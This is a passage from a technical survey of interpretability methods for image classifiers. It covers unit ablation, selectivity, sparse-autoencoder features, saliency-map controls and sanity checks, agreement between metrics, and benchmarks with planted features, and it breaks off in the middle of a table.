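In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to test the first claim by comparing each unit's activity with labelled concepts such as objects, materials and textures. A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the 1% of positions, across all images, where a unit was most active. A segmentation model marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The score is the intersection over union:

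$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where the unit is highly active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where either is true}}$$

Each unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept. The labels for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer included 51 kinds of object, although the network had been trained only on scene names. *Network Dissection* also examined whether random combinations of units would match concepts equally well, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the actual units matched them significantly better.

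Even so, a unit's label can make it seem a cleaner detector than its score supports. Unit 150 was labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. If aeroplanes cover 1% of all pixels, that score means only about 17% of the unit's highly active area lies on aeroplanes, and the share is smaller if they cover less. The unit's peak activation was more informative. A simple threshold on it separated ImageNet's aeroplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

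Overlap is also only a correlation, since snow tends to appear with slopes and sky. To find out what makes a unit respond, an experimenter can cover part of the image and measure the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can predict the result. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and made two copies of each. In one copy, they placed a square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

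Most of the 323 online participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. Some saw feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, and others saw photographs or a mixture. Accuracy was about 67% with feature visualisations, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%.

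Carelessness probably doesn't explain the results, because the two researchers who designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. The test also used fairly favorable conditions, with strongly activating photographs and the two most different positions for the square. However, a square of fixed size can't isolate a small feature, and some units were much easier to predict than others. The results give reason to distrust descriptions of units based only on looking at pictures.

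In a transformer, a unit may be active at one image patch because of what is in other patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) studied this in CLIP, a model that links images and text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned patterns, called features, only a small share of which are active at once. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts such features as units too. The CLIP study ran insertion tests that measured a feature's activation as patches were restored. Restoring patches in order of their estimated effect on the feature recovered its activation much faster than starting with the patches where it was most active.

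### How to ablate a unit

To test the second claim, the experimenter does the following:

1. Choose the units to test. If the choice depends on their measured importance, use a separate set of images for it, as Bau and colleagues did.
2. Measure the unchanged network's accuracy on held-out images, both overall and for each class.
3. Fix the chosen units' outputs at zero or at their mean. In a convolutional network, this means the whole channel. Leave everything else unchanged and don't retrain.
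4. Measure both kinds of accuracy again.
5. Repeat the test with equally many random units from the same layer. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which ablates neurons in models that process images and text, averages the results of ten random sets.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a unit's activation with its mean harmed performance significantly more than setting it to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that many units in such networks are inactive on most images, so the later layers often receive zeros. This explanation doesn't apply to layers whose outputs are rarely near zero.

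*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, expresses each replacement value as a dose of the unit's class signal, where 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Suppose a unit averages 10 on dog photographs and 2 on all others. Setting it to 6, midway between the two averages, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero on a dog photograph is a dose of −1.5, which makes its output less dog-like than it typically is on photographs without a dog. If dogs are rare in the data, the unit's overall mean is close to 2, so setting it to the mean is a dose of about −1. Both standard ablations would therefore give the later layers evidence against a dog instead of no evidence.

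### Selectivity and importance

A unit that responds to only one class looks as if it should matter more than one that responds a little to everything. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

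Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095 for a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

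Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, but no single unit's ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

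Overall accuracy hides this damage because it averages over all the classes. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. These results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues on overall importance, and also show that selective units matter to particular classes.

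The worst-hit of 365 classes will lose some accuracy by chance, even if the ablated unit does nothing useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer, as a control. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy in the control than when they ablated actual units. Both figures are for the worst of 365 classes, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

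Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, since with only ten classes a 50-point loss in one would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, may also have contributed. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues tested used it, and both teams found that it makes individual units less specific to a class.

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class test to groups of units. They ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts. The four most important responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column below gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where chance is 50%.

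| Units ablated | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across classes. Ablating each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while ablating the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points, so the number of ablated units can't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison on AlexNet, where ablating ten units chosen for a class lowered its accuracy by over 40 points and ablating ten random units barely changed it.

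This is strong evidence that the network needs these small groups to recognise those classes, but weaker evidence that the snow unit helps *because* it responds to snow, since the ranking was based only on how much removing each unit harmed recognition of the class.

### Searching for channels that are enough

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest set of channels that can preserve a prediction. Their mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiplies that channel's activations. For a chosen number of channels $a$, an optimiser looks for

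$$m_a=\arg\max_m\;\big[s(m\odot h)-\lambda R_a(m)\big]$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations for one image, $s$ is the class's logit, and $R_a$ is a penalty that is zero only if the mask keeps exactly $a$ channels and switches off the rest. A large $\lambda$ enforces this. They repeat the search for different values of $a$ and take the smallest that gives at least the original logit. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a GoogLeNet layer were enough. The next smaller size they tried was 20.

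This search differs from ablating units one at a time because it considers the channels together and tests whether a set of them is sufficient. In the four-patch model, where removing either ear alone changes nothing, it would keep one ear and the collar. It would leave out the other ear, so the network may still use a channel that is missing from the final set.

The optimiser may also find a combination of channels that gives a high score but has little to do with how the network normally reaches it. Switching off channels that hold evidence against the class also raises the score. One check would be to run the same search for a wrong class. If 25 channels could raise that class to a high score too, finding 25 for the right class would be weak evidence that the network normally relies on them.

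### Redundancy and compensation

Units can be redundant, like a person's two ears. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can lead a network to store copies of the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that this redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show that testing layers one at a time can badly underestimate their joint effect. They ablated whole layers instead of units, in an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which process the image patches as a sequence. Ablating one of the smallest model's six attention layers lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, but ablating all six lowered it by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the separate losses. Across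 three model sizes and both types of layer, the joint loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum. With scrambled disturbances of the same size, it was at most 2.5 times the sum.

Removing a unit can also have a small effect because later layers then produce different outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers in language models partly made up for an ablated layer, without any change to the weights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent repair can come from a counterweight that was already there. Suppose a unit adds 4 to a class score, and a later unit always subtracts half of what the first one adds. Ablating the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The network seems to have repaired half the damage, but the later unit's calculation hasn't changed. Recording the later layers' activations at several replacement values, instead of only at zero,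 would help to reveal such a counterweight.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn, because it tests a network that was trained with those units present, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out. *Selectivity considered harmful* avoids this problem by encouraging or discouraging selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs, which ablating the finished network would not reveal.

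### Damage from an unnatural internal state

Ablation can give the later layers a combination of activations they never received in training, much as a grey patch can make an image unlike the training images. To estimate the damage from this disturbance alone, Kousar and Zia calculated the change that mean ablation made to a layer's output, then shuffled it among the channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters the network at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the layer computed.

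On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage to the smallest MambaVision model. Averaged over its 12 layers, the shuffled ablation was worse by 0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.044 worse to 0.016 better. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation was significantly worse than the shuffled one in five of 12 layers, by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect lost content.

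Ablating one layer of MambaVision caused an average drop of only 0.34 points, so there was little damage to explain and the near-tie is less striking than it seems. The shuffled change can also be unnatural in its own way. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. A small drop after a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that the removed content mattered, but a tie with the shuffled version doesn't prove that the content was irrelevant.

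### Whether the unit carries the concept

If a unit carries a concept to the output, ablating it should mainly harm predictions that depend on that concept, and activating it should push the output towards the concept. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested both effects. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces harmed the model's ability to identify faces, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. Activating the face-selective units made the model more likely to report a face, whatever the image showed. These results are better evidence for the third claim than a drop in accuracy alone, though they concern a large group of units rather than a single unit.

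A unit's activity can even be misleading about its effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) grouped a vision transformer's hidden units by their activity and, separately, by their contributions to the output. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the activity-based groups linked to a class harmed other classes more than that class. This suggests some units are active for a class but lower its score. The toy network in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) has an active unit whose net contribution is zero, which can happen when a unit raises the output along one path and lowers it along another. Ablating such a unit measures only the combined effect, so the experimenter has to test the paths separately.

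Researchers train SAEs to separate patterns that a single unit may mix together, but suppressing an SAE feature can still have little effect on the prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in an aircraft classifier, masking the image regions linked to selected features often affected the prediction, while suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and never changed the final answer. An image region contains far more than one feature represents, so testing only by masking regions would have made the features seem more important than they were.

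SAE features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image encoder and paired each feature with the most similar one from another seed. He then ablated each feature of a pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. A pair passed if

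$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta_2-\delta_1\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Some failures may happen because one SAE splits a feature that the other keeps whole. A different cut-off would also change the percentages. Even so, a claim that a model relies on a particular SAE feature needs to be checked by training a second SAE from another seed and seeing whether ablating the matching feature has the same effect. Ablating a new unit of the same channel doesn't need this check.

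## Controls and repeatability

A saliency map can beat a random ranking without containing any information about the network. It may do so because it marks compact regions, follows edges or gives higher scores near the middle of the picture. To rule out one of these explanations, the experimenter needs a control that has the same property but is made without using the network's prediction.

### What each control rules out

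| Control | What the map has to beat |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | The damage from removing that many pixels anywhere |
| Random mask of the same size and shape | The damage from a hole of that shape |
| Edge detector | A tracing of the picture's outlines |
| Centred blob | The tendency of objects to be in the middle |
| The same method's map for another image | The method's usual texture, smoothness and position |
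| The same method's map for another class | Whatever the method marks in this image for any class |

The result from a single random ranking is noisy, so the experimenter should average over many. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues used 100 random rankings in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). The random masks must also have the same shape as the masks being tested, since random blocks reduced accuracy far more than random pixels in ROAR.

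The simplest matched control moves the map's mask to a random position. If the object is in the middle of the image, however, the moved mask will mostly cover background, and even a map that always marks the centre would beat the control. A map from another image is a stricter control because it keeps the method's bias towards certain positions. A map of the same image for another class is stricter still, but the two classes should be unrelated. Two breeds of dog share much of their evidence, so a tie between their maps doesn't mean the method has failed.

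### A centred blob that rivals the best heat map

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to a detector of AI-generated photographs in shop reviews. It compared 18 maps, three of which were made without using the detector: random noise, a centred blob and an edge map. The test images were 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region and 60 entirely generated images.

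Average precision over pixels (1 is perfect) measures how well each map overlaps with the edited region. A second measure is the average drop in the detector's logit after the highest-ranked parts are blurred. The last two columns give each map's drop minus the random map's drop on the same images, with 95% intervals.

| Map | Overlap | Advantage, edited images | Advantage, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
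| Random | 0.170 | – | – |
| Centred blob | 0.462 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
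| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |

The blob matches the best map, the researchers' own region ensemble, on overlap. It does well because large edits nearly always cover the centre. On the eight largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 and the ensemble 0.743, while on 58 small edits, the blob scored 0.290 and the ensemble 0.336. In the masking test on generated images, however, blurring the centre lowered the logit less than blurring random regions did.

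Twelve of the 17 other maps beat the random map on edited images, and eight did on generated ones. Some of these wins are weak. One map's advantage on edited images was only 0.045, hardly more than the centre blob's 0.037, and the blob's interval is wide. Subtracting the blob's drop on each image, instead of the random map's, would show which methods do better than marking the centre.

The result also depends on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one. When the output hardly varies, a masking test can't separate good maps from bad ones. On that version, replacing the blur with the mean colour reversed the sign of the region-based maps' advantage. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat that check on the final detector, so the ranking of maps on that detector comes from a single fill.

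### Randomising the network

Another control, introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), changes the network instead of the map. The experimenter computes a map for an image, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. If the two maps are alike, the map can't be describing what the network learned.

The main randomisation test starts with the layer nearest the output and continues down the network until every layer's weights are random. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. A related check trains a new network on shuffled labels. This network can memorise the training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its attribution maps should differ from the original network's.

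Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector.

The outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of an ImageNet network, and the ranking by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

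The image's outline remains in an Integrated Gradients map after the weights are randomized because the method multiplies by the input. For a linear model and a black baseline, pixel $i$ gets the attribution $w_ix_i$. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.01, the first will get the larger absolute attribution for almost any random weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights. Integrated Gradients can therefore pass or fail the sanity check depending on whether the experimenter discards the signs of the attributions.

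Passing the check doesn't show that a map is faithful. A map that ranks the pixels in the reverse of the correct order changes as much as the correct map when the weights change, so it passes too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise also passes. The usual similarity measures are close to zero for two unrelated noise maps, which counts as a perfect result. The check therefore favours methods with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient.

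An attribution map fails the randomisation test if it stays similar after the network's weights are randomised, but failing isn't conclusive either. When the experimenter randomises only the upper layers, the lower ones still work as before. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a correct map should give the lake a value near zero both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network and found that its logits stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

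They also found that guided backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a masking test, although guided backpropagation did worse than both in the randomisation check. This is weaker evidence against the check, because several of the researchers helped to invent LRP and the disagreement doesn't show which test is at fault. The argument about noise doesn't depend on this result.

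The test result also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to mark, so maps for a trained and a random network may both mark it correctly. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs and the label depended on only one. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

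Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, ran the check on eight datasets and counted a rank correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 as a failure. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all eight. Score-CAM and XRAI, which marks segments, failed on many of them, although their inventors had reported that they passed. Score-CAM's inventors had judged the maps only by eye, and XRAI's had tested only handwritten digits, where it does pass. The check has to be repeated for each new dataset and network.

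*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the weight-randomization check. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomized. Both still test only whether the map depends on the weights. The original check remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

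### Whether images and metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their statistics from psychometrics, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. Here each image acts as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

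The experiment used one network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on three metrics. Two metrics averaged the drop in score from removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order and the other in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order. The third, called faithfulness, was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in score from replacing that pixel alone.

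The highest alpha was 0.48, for MoRF removal with the mean colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and to 0.13 with random colours as the fill. The average scores were still precise because there were many images. A low alpha means that the method with the best average may not be the best on the next image. It doesn't show whether the metric is noisy or whether different methods suit different images.

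The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. These are the rank correlations across images, computed separately for each of the five kinds of map:

| Metrics compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF with mean colour and with random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| MoRF and single-pixel faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| LeRF and single-pixel faithfulness | −0.22 | −0.09 |

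The 0.77 correlation between MoRF and LeRF probably doesn't mean that the two metrics agree. A large score drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) and bad when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF), so if these are raw drops, metrics that agreed would correlate negatively. The positive correlation suggests that some images lose a lot of score whichever pixels are removed first. Subtracting the drop that a random ranking produces on the same image would remove part of this effect.

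The edge detector was also among the best maps in LeRF removal, which shows a fault in the metric, because this control ignores the network. It gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little information.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods, with 256 correctly classified images from each of the eight datasets. Most metrics again correlated weakly with one another. Versions of the same metric with different fills correlated more strongly. On ImageNet, MoRF deletion with a constant colour had a correlation of 0.87 with the blurred version and 0.85 with the random-fill version. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54.

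The correlations offer only weak support for the conclusion that one fill is usually enough and that either MoRF or LeRF can be dropped, because they compare scores across images for one attribution method at a time. Two versions of a metric can identify the same images as hard and still rank the attribution methods differently, as MoRF and LeRF did in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

### Testing the metrics themselves

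Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics by disturbing the image or the network's weights. Their tool, MetaQuantus, averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the p-value from comparing a metric's scores before and after a disturbance too small to change the predicted class
- one minus the p-value after a disturbance large enough to change it
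- the share of places in the ranking of attribution methods that the small disturbance leaves unchanged
- the share of scores that get worse after the large disturbance.

On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a MoRF deletion test, scored highest of ten metrics, at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which resembles Sensitivity-*n*, scored lowest, at 0.480. Small disturbances to the image left only 34% of the places in its ranking of three attribution methods unchanged, and small disturbances to the weights left only 33%. Two unrelated rankings of three methods would match in a third of places on average, so this metric's ranking for a single image was no more repeatable than chance.

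The averages look worse than they are, because few metrics could get close to 1. If a small disturbance adds only harmless random noise to the scores, the p-value will average about 0.5, which limits the total to 0.875. A high total doesn't mean that a metric measures faithfulness, since Sparseness, which measures only how concentrated a map is, got 0.636. Hedström and colleagues say that validity can't be tested without knowing the correct explanations.

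Metrics that draw random samples need to be rerun on the same images to check whether their scores are repeatable. Gevaert and colleagues ran Sensitivity-*n* 100 times and found that the random choice of pixels caused much of the variation in its scores on large photographs. Removing random segments instead of random pixels made the scores much more stable.

### Comparing two methods on the same images

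Suppose three methods, P, Q and R, have these deletion areas on eight images (lower is better):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| R | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Q − P | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
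| R − P | −0.02 | 0.34 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Q and R have the same mean, 0.03 worse than P's. But Q is worse than P on every image, while R is better than P on seven of the eight images and much worse on the other.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of images. With eight images, $t$ is 2.36. For Q − P the interval runs from 0.024 to 0.036, so P's lead is clear. Treating the two rows as unrelated samples would give −0.16 to 0.22, which hides it.

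For R − P, the interval is −0.07 to 0.13. The formula is unreliable here because image 2 dominates, so a bootstrap is a useful check. It resamples the eight images with replacement thousands of times and recomputes the mean difference each time. About 34% of the resamples will leave out image 2, and R beats P in all of those. Eight images are too few to tell whether failures like the one on image 2 are common.

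Gevaert and colleagues counted the images on which DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, a similar method that takes much less computation. DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT scored better on the majority of handwritten digits by almost every metric. The extra computation may be worthwhile for photographs but not for digits.

All these intervals assume independent images. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs but only 217 scenes, since some edits shared a background. Resampling whole scenes instead of single photographs widened their intervals by 5% to 64%. Comparing many methods also makes some appear better by chance, so Gevaert and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

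## Trying the test on models whose reasons are known

Rerunning a masking test can show that its results are consistent, but checking whether they are right takes a case with a known correct answer. An experimenter can build such a case and use it to calibrate the test:

1. Build a dataset or a network so that the features behind the prediction are known.
2. Draw the correct map for each image, and some wrong ones, such as a map that marks an irrelevant region of the same size and shape.
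3. Run the masking test on all the maps, with the same replacement value, steps and target score as in the real study.
4. Count how often the correct map gets the best score.

One way to get a network whose reasons are known is to plant a feature in the data, such as a watermark that appears in only one class, and train the network on that data. The resulting network is realistic, but some doubt remains about what it learned. The other way is to set the weights by hand, which removes that doubt but makes the network artificial.

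### A watermark and a bad fill

Suppose a network has to detect a white watermark. The image has four patches, A to D. Patch A is white (brightness 255) in watermarked images and dark grey (20) in the others, while B, C and D are always dark grey. For each patch, let $d$ be 0 if the patch is dark grey and 1 if it has any other colour. We set the weights so that the score for "watermarked" is

$$s=\max\big(0,\;0.9\,d_A-0.3\,(d_B+d_C+d_D)\big)$$

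Every watermarked image scores 0.9 and every other image scores 0. The subtraction never comes into play on these images, because B, C and D never change. The correct map therefore ranks A first. These are the deletion curves for that map and for a wrong one that ranks A last:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey fill, correct map | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
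| Dark grey fill, wrong map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Black fill, correct map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Black fill, wrong map | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Masking with black (0) reverses the result, even though black looks almost the same as the dark grey background. The network treats a black patch in position A as a watermark because the patch isn't dark grey. Black patches elsewhere trigger the subtraction, which no real image does.

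Insertion doesn't reveal the mistake. On a black canvas, the correct map has an insertion area of 0.34 and the wrong map 0.56, where higher is better. The wrong map scores higher because it restores the background first, which returns the image to colours the network was designed for. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes this as a general bias of insertion tests, which favour maps that bring the model back into distribution in as few steps as possible. Combining the two removal orders doesn't help either, since the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves is −0.225 for the correct map and 0.225 for the wrong one. The mean colour would fail in the same way as black, because if half of the images have a watermark, the mean brightness is about 49, which is not dark grey either.

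An experimenter who planted the feature can catch this, because they still have the image without the watermark. Putting the original pixels back lowers the score from 0.9 to 0, while filling the area with black leaves it at 0.9. A fill whose effect differs this much from that of the original pixels is unsuitable for the network.

### Planting features in photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each one used:

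| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Yang and Kim used these networks to compare attribution maps, but the networks would also suit a masking test. Masking the object should sharply reduce the object network's accuracy without affecting the scene network's. If the scene network's accuracy also falls, the fill is probably the cause.

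They also tried to vary a feature's importance gradually by pasting a dog into every image of one to ten scene classes, always including bamboo forests. They expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more classes. With dogs in up to six classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. With dogs in seven or more, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The ground truth is therefore precise enough to separate an important dog from an unimportant one, but not to rank the ten networks.

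A network trained on such images can partly ignore the dog. Even when only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 78% of them without one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, closed this loophole by making the original photographs useless for the task. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned new labels by coin toss, and then altered only the images labelled positive, for instance by adding a watermark. If each image keeps its true label with probability $r$, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

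$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

which is 50% for a coin toss. Of their 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% on test images, so those 70 must have used the alteration.

The ground truth in this design is a region, with no ranking of the pixels inside it. The watermark's position varied within a rectangle, and a network can treat an empty rectangle as evidence for the negative class, so Zhou and colleagues count the whole rectangle as relevant in every image. SHAP, the best of their five attribution methods, placed only 69% of its attribution inside the relevant regions, which covered 40% of the image on average.

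Deletion also cannot show that a network's answer depends on a rectangle being empty, because filling the rectangle with a perfect copy of the background changes nothing. The experimenter would have to add a watermark to show that dependence.

Li and colleagues checked a retraining test by planting class information in the masks. In one version of CIFAR-10, they removed a central circle from each image. In the other, they also removed a small area at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both versions lost most of the object, so a sound test should score them about equally. The network retrained on the first version reached 66% accuracy, while the one retrained on the second reached 88% because it could use the position of the edge hole to identify the class.

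### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated images of artificial birds, so they could remove a part by rendering the bird again without it instead of choosing a fill. They gave each of the 50 species its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images and labelled each of these images with every species that the remaining parts allowed. A bird without a beak therefore resembles images the network was trained on.

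They applied three tests based on removal. The preservation and deletion checks resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they count how often the prediction stays the same with only the marked parts, or changes without them. Single deletion removes one part at a time and correlates the drops in the logit with the attributions, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. Higher is better on all three:

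| Network and method | Preservation | Deletion | Single deletion |
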